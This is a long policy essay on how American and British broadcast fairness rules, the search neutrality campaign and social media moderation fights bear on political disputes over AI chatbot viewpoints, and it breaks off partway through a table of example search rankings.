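# What broadcast fairness and search neutrality disputes predict about fights over AI viewpoints

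## The earlier disputes and how to reason from them

Disputes over political fairness in private media begin when a government, a party or a candidate accuses a company of favouring one side in the information it carries. American officials have had this argument with radio stations since the 1920s, with search engines since the 2000s and with social media companies since the 2010s. They are now having it with the makers of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Chatbots answer questions in ordinary prose using large language models, software that learns to write from vast quantities of text.

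The older disputes produced rules, court rulings and a good deal of evidence about how companies behave under pressure. Only some of this applies to chatbots.

### Radio, search and social media

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, set out the fairness doctrine in a 1949 report. The doctrine required every station to give a reasonable share of its airtime to controversial issues of public importance and to air contrasting views on them. According to *Fairness Doctrine*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report, stations had to identify the important opposing views and the people best able to present them, rather than wait for opponents to ask for time. They also had to give the time free if no sponsor would pay. The issue could be anything from workers' rights to the building of a nuclear plant. The equal-time rule, a statute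 still in force, is narrower and covers only candidates. It requires a station that gives airtime to one candidate to offer it to rivals, with exemptions for news. The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969, in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC*. It relied chiefly on the scarcity rationale, the argument that government may regulate broadcasters' content because there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants one. The FCC dropped the doctrine in 1987 after concluding that it discouraged stations from covering controversial issues.

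The search neutrality movement began with a commercial complaint. Foundem, a British price-comparison site, ranked in Google's top three results until June 2006, when a change to Google's algorithm dropped it to the seventies. Yahoo and Microsoft continued to rank it near the top. As Phillips-Brown recounts in *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023), Foundem's founders then began the campaign for search neutrality, the principle that a search engine should rank results only by relevance. They accused Google of self-preferencing, which means ranking its own services above those of rivals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law, investigated and closed the case in January 2013. In the *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Google's Search Practices* (2013), the commissioners concluded that Google had changed its results mainly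 to improve them. European regulators took a harsher view and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017.

By then the phrase had spread well beyond price comparison. Grimmelmann (2010), in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, counted eight meanings its advocates had given it and thought none of them would make a sensible rule. A plainly political version of the idea reached a wide public in August 2018, when President Trump accused Google and other companies of suppressing conservative voices. He cited no evidence, as Superville noted in the Associated Press report *Trump accuses Google of 'rigged' search results* (2018).

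The fights over social media concerned content moderation, a platform's decisions to remove, label, demote or promote what its users post. Some such decisions are unavoidable, since Facebook's users alone share more than 100 billion messages a day. Many conservatives believed that the decisions fell harder on them, and in 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop this. The Texas law barred the largest platforms from blocking or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. Florida's law barred them from demoting posts by or about political candidates. Both laws also made platforms explain removals to the users concerned. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) that Texas officials acted because they thought the feeds skewed against conservatives. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts but made clear that Texas was unlikely to win on the main feeds of Facebook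 and YouTube. State legislatures wrote the rules in these disputes, and the platforms' trade associations challenged them in court. No federal agency played the role that the FCC had played in broadcasting.

### Whom the First Amendment binds

In all of these disputes, the First Amendment bars government from abridging the freedom of speech but places no such limit on private companies. The Supreme Court stated this plainly in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). A private nonprofit ran the public-access television channels in Manhattan. Two producers made a film that criticised it, and the nonprofit later suspended them from its services. They sued, arguing that it had punished them for what the film said, and the Court ruled against them. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the Free Speech Clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors", and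 that a private body does not become part of the government by giving other people a place to speak. His examples were grocery stores with community bulletin boards and comedy clubs with open-mic nights. The city had chosen the nonprofit and the state regulated it heavily, but neither fact made it part of the government.

A user whose post Facebook deletes has no First Amendment claim against Facebook, and a user whose question a chatbot declines has none against the chatbot's maker. The Constitution does not forbid such decisions, though politicians often call them censorship. But if a legislature orders the company to publish what it would rather leave out, the company can go to court and assert its editorial discretion, a speaker's legally protected freedom to choose what to include, exclude and emphasise. This is why, in the case law, the owners of stations, search engines and platforms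 invoke free speech, while the people who feel silenced by them argue for regulation.

The protection has limits. Courts have allowed government more say over broadcasters than over newspapers, reasoning that broadcast frequencies are scarce. Private speakers must also obey ordinary law, including the law against deceiving customers. The FTC (2026) has proposed a policy under which a company that secretly steers its chatbot's answers toward an ideological goal may be violating Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

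### Political bias, self-dealing and error

People who call an information service biased may be making any of three complaints. Political bias means favouring a party, candidate or ideology. Commercial self-dealing means favouring the owner's business. Factual error means telling people something false, whoever benefits. In Phillips-Brown's hypothetical case of political bias, the operators of a search engine sympathise with a politician's party, so they bury an exposé about her far down the results. Foundem's complaint was about commercial self-dealing and did not involve ideology.

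Each of these complaints needs a different kind of proof. To judge the charge of self-dealing, the FTC's staff reviewed more than nine million pages of documents, studied what users clicked on, and asked whether Google had changed its results to shut out competitors or to serve users better. One important piece of evidence was that Google would demote its own content when ranking it high made the results worse for users. A charge of factual error can be judged by comparing the answer with the record. Political bias is harder to prove than either because the accuser has to say what an even-handed answer would be, and the other side will usually dispute that.

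These disputes are also harder to resolve when intent is unclear. In January 2026, TikTok users reported trouble with videos that mentioned words such as "ICE", the initials of the federal immigration agency, and "Epstein". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, accused the company of suppressing criticism of President Trump and opened a review under state law. TikTok blamed a systems failure, according to Reuters' *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026). Someone whose video is missing can't tell whether an employee buried it or a server failed, and only evidence from inside the company can settle the question. The FTC's proposed policy on AI makes a similar distinction between deliberate ideological steering and "hallucinations", false statements that no one intended a language model to produce, as the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reported in *FTC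 Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026).

Officials sometimes combine complaints about bias with complaints about factual error. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbot answers that he called both biased and factually inaccurate. His office announced the letters in *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. The answers had placed Trump last in response to a request that The Jerusalem Post printed in full: "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." An answer to that request may well contain false statements that someone could check. But the order of the five names is a judgement, and calling it factually inaccurate assumes that a correct ranking exists.

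Complaints of this sort come from both American parties. Trump and Bailey are Republicans, and Newsom is a Democrat. NOTUS reported in *Democrats Are Taking Claims of Anti-Trump Censorship on TikTok Seriously* that Democratic lawmakers responded to the TikTok episode with renewed calls to regulate social media. Newsom made his accusation days after TikTok's Chinese owner completed a deal that put the American service under a majority US-owned venture. The timing suggests that which party complains may depend on who seems to be in charge of a company, though one episode is weak evidence for a general rule.

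In May 2026 Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to the heads of seven AI companies about the coming midterm elections. They warned that "a small bias in either direction can shape voter perception" (*Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election*, Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, 2026). They also asked about accuracy and gave the companies 30 days to explain their precautions, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. A few complaints fit none of the three headings. When Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in July 2025, a group of senators from both parties demanded answers (*Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Colleagues Demand Answers about Grok's Blatant Antisemitic Language on X*, Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper, 2025). They objected to hateful speech, and would presumably have objected just as much if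 Grok had been fair to both parties.

### When a past pattern predicts anything

Supporters and opponents of internet regulation both reason from the history of broadcasting. Samples and Matzko (2020), in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest*, explain that supporters borrow from the rules for radio and television because the digital era offers few precedents for government oversight. Samples and Matzko cite the same history to warn that officials who hold a vague power to act in the "public interest" will use it on their critics.

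Radio stations, search engines and chatbots all bring political information to millions of people, but that similarity is too loose to predict how a rule will work or what a court will decide. A pattern from the past predicts something about chatbots only if one can identify the feature that produced it and show that chatbots share that feature. Identifying the feature is usually harder, because the earlier disputes are few and technology, law and politics were all changing together in each of them.

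The first example is a pattern that passes. People argued about search engines for years without agreeing on a standard of neutral ranking. Phillips-Brown's explanation is that relevance has several dimensions, and nothing in the idea of relevance fixes how much each should count. Someone who types "hurricane" might want a definition, the death toll or the effect of global warming, and a page that does well on one of these may do badly on another. Whoever builds the ranking must therefore use some further value to settle the order. This argument assumes that no weighting of the dimensions is the right one, which some philosophers dispute. On this account, people failed to agree because a search request leaves open how to weigh the things it asks about.

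Bailey's example has that feature. One could rank presidents on antisemitism by their own remarks, their appointments, their policy toward Israel or how firmly their governments prosecuted hate crimes, and each criterion might produce a different order. People will probably keep disputing whether chatbots answer such requests neutrally, even if the engineering improves. This prediction does not extend to political questions with a single correct answer, such as the date of an election.

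Robert Shuler was a Methodist minister in Los Angeles whose radio station had some 600,000 regular listeners around 1930. His broadcasts about a fraud scandal drove the district attorney and the city prosecutor, Lloyd Nix, out of office. When the station's licence came up for renewal before the Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, Nix represented the complainant and all but ran the hearing. The commission refused the renewal, and an appeals court upheld the refusal, reasoning that denying renewal because of past programmes was not censorship. Samples and Matzko point out that in the same period the Supreme Court stopped Minnesota from silencing a newspaper that had attacked officials there.

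Shuler's enemies beat him because his radio station needed a government licence that expired, and the commission could consider what he had said on air when deciding whether to renew it. The newspaper needed no licence, and neither does a company that offers a chatbot in the United States, so his case gives no reason to predict that American officials will take a chatbot off the market the same way. It would be a fair warning in a country that made chatbot companies renew a licence. Anyone who predicts that American officials will shape chatbots to their liking has to identify another means of pressure, such as a government contract, and show that companies yield to it.

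## How the fairness doctrine worked and what it did to broadcasting

The fairness doctrine replaced a stricter rule. In 1939 Mayflower Broadcasting applied for the frequency of WAAB, a Boston radio station, and the hearing came to focus on editorials that WAAB had aired for its owners' favoured candidates. In 1941 the FCC renewed WAAB's licence after the owners promised to stop, but its decision also banned editorials by any station. *The Sordid History of the Fairness Doctrine* (Matzko, 2021) quotes the FCC's reasoning that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate." Station owners objected, and the 1949 report let them air their own opinions provided they also aired opposing ones.

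The FCC made little use of the new doctrine until 1963. That year, it ruled in the Cullman Broadcasting case that if a station had sold time to one side of an issue and had not aired the other side elsewhere in its programming, it had to give the other side free reply time when no sponsor would pay. In 1967 it added two narrower rules. The personal attack rule required a station to offer reply time to anyone whose honesty, character or integrity was attacked during discussion of a controversial issue. The political editorial rule required a station that endorsed one candidate to offer time to the others.

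Repeal took much longer than most accounts suggest. The FCC concluded in 1985 that the doctrine did more harm than good, but left it in force because Congress might have written it into law in 1959. In 1986 the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) ruled that Congress had not. Congress then passed a bill to make the doctrine law, but President Reagan vetoed it. In August 1987 the FCC dropped the doctrine while deciding a complaint by the Syracuse Peace Council about a television station's advertisements for a nuclear power plant. The D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in 1989, and in 2000 it ordered the FCC to abolish the two reply rules as well. The FCC deleted the last traces of the doctrine from its rulebook in 2011, with no practical effect. The equal-time rule for candidates survives, and in January 2026 the FCC told broadcasters to read the rule's exemption for news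 interviews more narrowly, according to Revolutions in Communication's *Fairness Doctrine & the Equal Time Rule*.

### How a complaint worked

The FCC relied on complaints from listeners, campaign groups and political parties rather than monitoring stations for balance. *Broadcast Fairness* (Rowan, 1984) traces how those complaints were processed, drawing on interviews with FCC staff, broadcasters and complainants.

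People with a complaint had to approach the station first. If they were not satisfied, they could write to the FCC, where a clerk logged the letter and an analyst read it. The FCC put about half of all letters in a file marked "No Response Necessary". It answered about half of the rest with a five-page form explaining what a proper complaint had to contain, and most people who received the form never wrote again.

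A complainant had to name the station, the date and time of the broadcast and the issue, explain why the issue was controversial and publicly important, summarise the views aired, and say whether the station had offered time for others. The complainant also had to give grounds for believing that the station had not aired contrasting views in its overall programming. This last requirement was the hardest for ordinary listeners, who had to know what the station had broadcast on days when they weren't listening. A complaint that met this standard made a prima facie case, meaning one that would succeed if nobody rebutted it. The D.C. Circuit (1979) explained that the FCC insisted on the standard because anyone with a vague grievance could otherwise force a station to retrieve recordings and transcripts of months of news.

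If the complaint passed, the FCC asked the station to reply, and the station listed what it had aired or planned to air on the issue. The FCC then decided whether the station's choices had been reasonable. Stations did not have to give each side equal time, and they had to cover only the major views in their community. The FCC's review was still intrusive. James McKinney, who ran the responsible FCC bureau, told a hearing in 1985 that his staff played the tapes, compared them with local newspapers, judged what words meant in context and finally took out stopwatches.

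The success of a fairness complaint depended heavily on how the complainant defined the issue. In the 1970s the American Security Council Education Foundation, a group that favoured higher military spending, analysed a year of the *CBS Evening News*. It sorted sentences by whether they treated the threat to American security as more serious than the government thought, about as serious, or less so. Only 3.5 percent fell into the first category and 62 percent into the last. The group presented these numbers to the FCC as proof of imbalance. The FCC rejected the complaint, and the D.C. Circuit agreed that "national security" was not an issue in the doctrine's sense. The study had combined arms talks, Vietnam, China and amnesty for draft evaders, and a view on one of these neither supported nor contradicted a view on another. The coding was also odd, because it counted anything an administration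 official said as support for current policy, even when the official was asking for more weapons. Anyone who scores a news source or a chatbot for slant must also decide which statements belong to one issue and what counts as the middle.

Complainants almost always lost. According to Rowan, the FCC received 10,301 fairness complaints and inquiries in fiscal 1980, asked the station to respond in 28 cases, and ruled against the station in six. That is about one in 1,700, but it understates how often stations lost, because 80 to 90 percent of the "complaints" were telephone calls, which could not lead to action by themselves. An election year brought only 1,000 to 2,000 letters, and six losses would be between one in 170 and one in 330 of those. Stations seem to have fared a little worse in fiscal 1973, when the FCC received about 2,400 complaints and asked for a response to 94 of them.

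A station that lost a fairness complaint usually had to give the other side some free airtime. In the spring of 1980, the San Francisco radio station KKHI ran 135 paid spots for a ballot measure on rent control and apparently none against it. After opponents complained, the FCC gave the station four days to answer, then rejected its answer as too vague. Within three weeks of the FCC's first letter, the station had given the opponents 42 free spots. A typical case took more than a year, but this one moved faster because a vote was coming.

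The FCC could also fine a station for breaking the personal attack rule, renew its licence for a shorter term than usual, or refuse to renew it. It refused a renewal on fairness grounds only once, in 1970, to WXUR, a station in Media, Pennsylvania, run by a group under the fundamentalist preacher Carl McIntire. Rowan calls WXUR a notorious offender that shut out opposing views, but the FCC's own hearing examiner had thought it "almost inconceivable" that any station could have aired a wider variety of opinion. The commissioners overruled him, partly because guests who disagreed with the hosts had to speak in a hostile setting. A divided appeals court upheld the refusal, but on the ground that the owners had misled the FCC about their plans.

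A station without a licence is worth almost nothing, so even one refusal in nearly four decades could worry broadcasters. A lawyer for the National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade body, told Rowan that broadcasters felt their licences were at risk whenever a fairness issue arose.

### Fred Cook's demand for reply time

The doctrine's most famous complainant was Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964. That November, a few weeks after Goldwater lost, WGCB, a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, aired a programme by the evangelist Billy James Hargis. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials and that Cook had worked for a publication with Communist ties. *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (Friendly, 1975) covers the broadcast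 in a chapter titled "The Attack Lasted Two Minutes".

Cook wrote to the station and asked for free time to reply, but WGCB offered to sell him time instead. He complained to the FCC, which decided that the broadcast was a personal attack. It said WGCB should have sent Cook a tape, transcript or summary of the programme and offered him time whether or not he could pay for it. Unlike in a libel suit, Cook did not have to prove that Hargis had said anything false. The station's owner went to court and lost at every level, ending with the Supreme Court's *Red Lion* decision in 1969.

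The justices did not know who was backing Cook. Magarian writes in *Substantive Media Regulation in Three Dimensions*, a 2008 law review article, that the Democratic National Committee had "effectively bankrolled" Cook's book. Matzko adds that the committee gave Cook research on his opponents and paid for his health insurance. This support did not make Hargis's attack fairer or weaken Cook's claim to a reply. The FCC required complainants to state many things, but it did not require them to name their financial backers.

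### Presidents, parties and pressure groups

Cook's complaint belonged to a larger campaign that began under President Kennedy. Conservative preachers and commentators had built a large radio audience by buying time on small independent stations. McIntire alone went from two stations in 1956 to more than 460 in 1963, by Matzko's count. In 1963 these broadcasters were attacking Kennedy's nuclear test ban treaty, which needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The White House secretly organised a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which threatened stations with fairness complaints unless they gave free time to the treaty's supporters. *Making the Fairness Doctrine Great Again* (Hazlett 2018) reports that small stations received such demands by the hundred, and describes the aim as a tax on dissent.

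The Democratic National Committee ran a similar operation for President Johnson's campaign in 1964. Its operatives boasted afterwards that the free airtime mattered less than their success in "inhibiting the political activity of these Right Wing broadcasts". Matzko puts that airtime at thousands of hours in a 2021 article but at hundreds in *Obama Is Wrong about the Fairness Doctrine* (2022), so the amount is unclear. The boast is good evidence of what the operatives wanted but weaker evidence of what they achieved, because they had reason to tell their employers that the campaign worked. Stations did drop conservative programmes in large numbers, but the Kennedy administration had also had the tax authorities audit the same broadcasters, hoping to cut off the donations that paid for their airtime. Nobody has separated the effect of the audits from that of the complaints.

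The Nixon administration wanted leverage over the television networks and *The Washington Post*. Jeb Magruder, a White House aide, wrote in a 1969 memo that the president had asked his staff 21 times in 30 days to act against coverage he thought unfair. Magruder proposed several responses, including an official monitoring system run through the FCC. After Nixon's re-election in 1972, the White House pushed for challenges to the *Post*'s television licences. Nixon's allies could have brought these challenges, which were not fairness complaints, without the doctrine. Two commenters made this point to the FCC in 1985, arguing that officials who wanted to pressure a broadcaster would always find a way. The FCC replied that the existence of other means of pressure did not justify keeping the doctrine as an additional one.

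Many conservatives also used the doctrine. Accuracy in Media, a conservative watchdog group, filed a complaint about an NBC documentary on private pensions that the network spent four years fighting. Phyllis Schlafly used the doctrine to get airtime for her campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment. The National Rifle Association still wanted to keep it in 1985. Such groups thought the networks leaned left, so a right of reply mattered more to them than to people content with the news. Demand for the rule came from whichever groups felt shut out, and those groups varied by medium and decade.

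### WLBT and cigarettes

Defenders of the doctrine usually start with WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi. Its managers, who supported segregation, interrupted network news when it covered civil rights, refused to air arguments for integration, and would not show black and white teenagers dancing together. When James Meredith tried to enrol as the first black student at the University of Mississippi, the general manager went on air to urge white viewers to rally on the campus and keep him out.

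In 1964 the United Church of Christ and local residents asked the FCC not to renew the licence, but the FCC renewed it for a year. The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in 1966. The FCC then renewed the licence again, and in 1969 the court overturned that renewal too. After a further contest, a biracial civic group took over the station and, in Magarian's account, made it a model of even-handed reporting. He calls the case perhaps the doctrine's signature achievement. The credit belongs to the complainants and the judges, though, because the FCC twice declined to use the doctrine against a station that had violated it for years.

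The case also troubled people who disliked what WLBT had stood for. When the FCC argued for repealing the doctrine, it listed its own short-term renewal of WLBT's licence among the cases in which stations had been put at risk for airing opinions that most people found abhorrent. The United Church of Christ answered that if the doctrine had curbed such stations in the 1960s, it had "served its purpose". The two sides agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether a licensing authority should ever consider what a station says, even when the station shuts out other speakers.

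The FCC stretched the doctrine furthest in 1967. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, complained that WCBS-TV in New York ran cigarette advertisements and gave no time to the case against smoking. The FCC agreed that the advertisements presented one side of a controversial issue, whether smoking was desirable, and told stations that carried them to make room for the other side. Stations began airing free anti-smoking messages, against the interests of the industry that bought the most advertising. Magarian regards this as the doctrine's greatest success in limiting advertisers' influence over what stations aired.

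The FCC struggled to decide which advertisements the doctrine should cover. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, asked it to treat advertisements for large cars and leaded petrol like those for cigarettes. Nearly any product has a critic, and if every commercial could count as an argument, stations would have to air replies all day. The FCC resisted the request and in 1974 stopped applying the doctrine to ordinary product advertising. The doctrine's wording did not distinguish cigarettes from petrol. The regulators drew that line themselves, largely because covering every commercial was unworkable.

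### Did the doctrine make stations say less?

Critics had warned since the 1960s that requiring stations to balance their coverage of controversial issues would lead them to avoid those issues. In 1974 the FCC saw "no credible evidence" of this. In 1985, under a chairman who had already argued in print for leaving programming to the market, it concluded that the requirement did lead stations to avoid controversial issues.

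The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) argues that the doctrine's two duties together gave stations a reason to limit their coverage of controversial issues. The first duty, to cover such issues, was easy to meet, and the FCC only once, in 1976, upheld a complaint that a station had ignored an important one. The second duty, to air contrasting views, applied whenever a station covered any controversial issue, and it produced nearly all the complaints. A station could therefore lower its risk by covering a few safe issues and avoiding the rest. The argument is sound, and it applies to any rule that penalises unbalanced statements but not silence. However, it doesn't show how many stations behaved this way.

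Some of the evidence concerned what broadcasters spent defending themselves against complaints. KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, spent at least $20,000 on lawyers and about 480 hours of executive and news staff time defending its coverage of a bond issue for a world's fair. The FCC cleared the station after 20 months. Spokane's three television stations had made a combined profit of about $494,000 in 1972. NBC spent around $100,000 on the pensions case, though it never had to air a reply.

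Broadcasters also described programmes they had dropped, and the National Association of Broadcasters supplied 45 examples. A radio station in Southern California cancelled a series on religious cults because of the possible cost of a complaint, and one in Pennsylvania cancelled a series on the Jewish organisation B'nai B'rith for a similar reason. A Nebraska television manager withdrew public announcements about inflation to avoid having to run opposing ones. The association's 1982 survey found that only 45 percent of responding stations had aired an editorial in the previous two years.

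Opponents of repeal, including the American Civil Liberties Union, called these statements self-serving. The FCC replied that they were credible because broadcasters who said they avoided controversy were admitting to poor journalism and perhaps to breaking the rules. That reply is only partly convincing, because nearly every broadcaster who took part wanted the doctrine gone and risked little by making such an admission to an agency that had made its sympathies plain. The survey figure is even weaker evidence, since nobody knows how many stations would have aired editorials without the doctrine.

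Better evidence of the chilling effect came from the doctrine's supporters. The Public Media Center, which helped activist groups win airtime, told the FCC with some pride about a campaign in California for a law requiring deposits on bottles. When the drinks industry began to buy advertisements against the law, the campaigners wrote to all 500 stations in the state. They demanded free spots to answer the industry's paid ones, and suggested that stations could avoid the problem by refusing to sell the industry any time. Fewer than a third of the stations sold the industry time. In Miami, ten stations refused advertisements from a tobacco industry group after receiving a similar letter. The National Rifle Association and a trade body for glass manufacturers, both of which wanted to keep the doctrine, reported that stations had refused their advertisements too. But nearly all of this evidence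 concerns paid advertising on ballot measures and public issues, where the Cullman ruling meant that one sale could oblige a station to give the other side free time, so it is much weaker evidence of a chilling effect on news.

Some owners were quite happy with the doctrine. Rowan quotes the manager of a profitable television station as saying of it, "We like it." A station that stuck to bland programming and kept good records could use its compliance to fend off anyone who challenged its licence.

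In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, Hazlett and Sosa (1997) used the doctrine's repeal to test its effects, comparing the formats of American radio stations before and after. They reasoned that if the doctrine had discouraged controversial speech, stations should have moved towards news, talk and public affairs once it was gone. The share of AM stations with such formats did rise, from roughly 7 percent in 1987 to roughly 28 percent in 1995. Hazlett and Sosa concluded that the doctrine had reduced informational programming.

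At the same time, listeners were leaving AM radio for FM, where music sounds better. The FCC counted over a thousand more AM stations than FM stations in 1974, but by 1985 FM was slightly ahead, with 4,979 stations to 4,787. AM owners needed programming that did not depend on sound quality, and talk was the obvious choice. Satellites had also made it cheap to send one programme to hundreds of stations. When Rush Limbaugh's show went national in 1988, a year after repeal, a small station could fill three hours a day with a star it could never have hired itself. Both changes would have produced more talk radio even with the doctrine in place, although repeal surely made a one-sided host easier to schedule.

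The timing is also a problem for the claim that the doctrine had a large chilling effect. Matzko himself says that commissioners appointed by President Carter had stopped enforcing it rigorously, and the six adverse rulings in fiscal 1980 are consistent with this. If enforcement had faded by then, the jump after 1987 came rather late. Owners may have feared the rule for as long as it was on the books, and the broadcasters' testimony partly supports this. But that explanation makes the claim harder to test, because the claim no longer predicts that less enforcement will bring more speech.

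Counting formats also doesn't measure balance, because a station that carries conservative hosts all day counts as informational, just like one that carries a debate. In 2007 *The Structural Imbalance of Political Talk Radio*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, found that 91 percent of weekday political talk on the stations of the five largest commercial owners was conservative. The doctrine was meant to secure both discussion of public issues and contrasting views within that discussion. After repeal, American radio carried much more discussion of public issues, but many stations carried less contrast in views. Hazlett and Sosa's numbers are evidence only about the amount of discussion. At most, the evidence as a whole shows that the doctrine kept some speech off the air, mainly paid advocacy and the programmes of small stations, but nobody knows how much.

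### The British rule

Britain kept its equivalent of the fairness doctrine. Under the Communications Act 2003, licensed television and radio stations must show "due impartiality" in news and in other programmes that deal with political controversy or current public policy. Newspapers and websites are exempt. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes the detailed code and investigates complaints. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme. Stations don't have to give every view equal time, and a presenter may argue a case as long as other views get proper weight.

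Recent disputes have centred on GB News, a channel launched in 2021 with many right-leaning presenters. In February 2024, an election year, it broadcast an hour of audience questions to Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister. Ofcom received 547 complaints and decided that neither the audience nor the presenter had challenged Sunak enough and that the programme lacked other significant views. In October 2024 Ofcom fined the channel £100,000, and GB News called the decision an attack on free speech.

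Ofcom had less success with its rule that politicians may not normally read the news. In March 2024 it found that five GB News programmes presented by Conservative members of parliament had broken the rule. The High Court overturned two of those decisions in February 2025 because Ofcom had applied a rule about news programmes to other kinds of programme. Ofcom then withdrew the other three decisions and proposed new wording for the rule. Even with a detailed code and decades of practice, a regulator and a court disagreed about which programmes a rule covered.

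Britain has opinionated political television under a rule that is in some ways stricter than the fairness doctrine was, which counts against the claim that balance rules always silence controversy. One likely reason is that a successful impartiality complaint in Britain doesn't get the complainant airtime. Ofcom may publish a finding, order the station to broadcast it or impose a fine, but a party cannot use the rule to get free spots, as the Democrats did with the fairness doctrine in 1964. The comparison is loose, though, because the BBC has a public duty to cover politics and a guaranteed income, so British audiences would hear plenty of political discussion even if the rule deterred every commercial station from airing it.

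### A partisan weapon or a public safeguard

Matzko sees the doctrine mainly as a tool that "established political interests" used to suppress speech they disliked, and Hazlett reads the history the same way. The record of 1963 and 1964 supports them, and the participants' own words leave little doubt about motive. Matzko does overstate in places. He writes that the station in the Mayflower case lost its licence, but the station kept it. He also gives no weight to WLBT's viewers or to the anti-smoking messages, the cases a defender of the doctrine would want explained.

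Magarian, a sympathetic critic of the doctrine, finds merit on both sides. He writes that supporters saw it as a way for the whole political community to hear a wide range of opinion, including opinion the majority disliked, despite resistance from owners and advertisers. Opponents thought it let officials and interest groups interfere with the news. He observes that even opponents mostly accepted that the FCC enforced the doctrine without open political bias, though at least one scholar thought its decisions tended to favour the party with most seats on the commission. Critics also complained that the doctrine favoured conventional opinion. Stations owed time only to "major" viewpoints, so the FCC had to decide which views were significant enough to be given time, and new or unpopular ones rarely qualified.

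The two readings can both be true. Matzko's evidence is about who filed complaints and why, while the claim that the FCC was fair is about how it ruled. The partisan campaigns did not need the FCC to rule in their favour. A letter cost the sender almost nothing, but the station that received it had to pay a lawyer, give away airtime or drop the programme. Dropping the programme was the cheapest option, and would have been even if every commissioner had been neutral. This kind of pressure helped the residents of Jackson much less, because WLBT's managers were committed to segregation and prepared to fight for years. The residents had to win a ruling, and for that they needed the courts.

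This suggests that under any new balance rule, including one for chatbots, even an impartial regulator is no protection if complaining costs little, answering costs a lot and the company can avoid complaints by saying less. Magarian proposes that a revived doctrine include rules to stop officials from manipulating its enforcement. Such rules might have restrained the Kennedy and Nixon White Houses, but they would not have restrained the Democratic National Committee, a private body exercising a right that the doctrine gave to everyone.

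## Search neutrality and the missing neutral ranking

In early 2010, more than two decades after the FCC dropped the fairness doctrine, the price-comparison site Foundem asked it to police fairness in search. Google had demoted Foundem in 2006. According to eWeek's *Why Foundem Is Lost in Google Complaint to FCC*, Foundem wanted rules of "non-discrimination and transparency" for search engines as well as for the companies that run internet networks.

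### The case for a rule

Foundem's founders, Adam and Shivaun Raff, had already filed a competition complaint with the European Commission in November 2009. They later set out their reasoning in Open Rights Group's *Would the Real Search Neutrality Please Stand Up*. Google often answered critics by saying that competition was "just a click away". The Raffs replied that this was true for users, who can switch to Bing, but not for websites, which have no other search engine through which to reach users as long as nearly everyone stays with Google. At the time, Google handled about 85 percent of searches worldwide. The argument resembles the scarcity rationale for regulating broadcasters, with one company's dominance taking the place of a shortage of frequencies.

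The Raffs' main target was Universal Search, which placed links to Google's own maps, shopping and other services high on its results pages. Their FCC filing cited MapQuest, once the leading American map site. The Register's *Why the Google antitrust complaint is not about Microsoft* (2010) reports that around the time Google Maps overtook MapQuest, 62 percent of MapQuest's traffic came from searches for its brand name, compared with 4.2 percent for Google Maps. The Raffs inferred that Google's placement, rather than the quality of its maps, explained the change. The figures are suggestive, but people would naturally search for an old, familiar brand by name whichever service was better.

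In *Federal Search Commission?*, the law professors Bracha and Pasquale (2008) had already argued more broadly that government should limit the power of search engines to manipulate their results, and that the First Amendment allowed it to do so. They were worried about public debate as well as commerce, since few people find a site that a dominant search engine ranks far down. Goldman, in *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines*, objected that they had concentrated on deliberate, manual suppression of particular websites. A rule against that would not affect most of the ranking, because software produces it by applying general criteria to billions of pages.

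### Why there is no unranked order

Grimmelmann thought search neutrality rested on a mistake about what a search engine is for. People use one because it puts some pages ahead of others. Goldman (2011), in *Grimmelmann on "Search Neutrality"*, highlights his line that favouring certain kinds of content "isn't a defect for a search engine—it's the point." A telephone network still works if the company stops discriminating between callers, but a search engine that stopped discriminating between pages would have nothing to offer, and the web has no natural order for it to return to.

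Grimmelmann found a different flaw in each definition he examined. Equal treatment of all websites would make search useless. Relevance, the Raffs' standard, is what users want, but he thought it was too vague for a regulator to enforce. A requirement to return only objectively good results would let officials decide what people may find. Full disclosure of the algorithm would help spammers climb the rankings. Yahoo and Microsoft had continued to rank Foundem highly, but he thought this showed only that Google had a different opinion of the site, not which company was wrong.

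The Raffs conceded that no two search engines will produce the same results, "nor should they", and that many queries have no right answer. They insisted only that an honest pursuit of relevance rules out arbitrary discrimination. That claim is much narrower than their slogan suggested, and it was the one regulators could use.

Balance is also harder to mandate in search rankings than in broadcasting. A station that lost a fairness complaint could make amends by airing one more programme. A search engine can't add a page to the top of its results without pushing another one down, so every correction gives someone else a reason to complain.

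### One query, three orders

Suppose someone searches the web for "health care bill" in the week Congress is due to vote on one. Three pages compete for the top place, and each has a score out of ten on three criteria that any engineer could defend.

| Page | Detail about the bill | Links from other sites | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official summary from Congress | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Newspaper analysis that criticises the bill | 6 | 9 | 4 |
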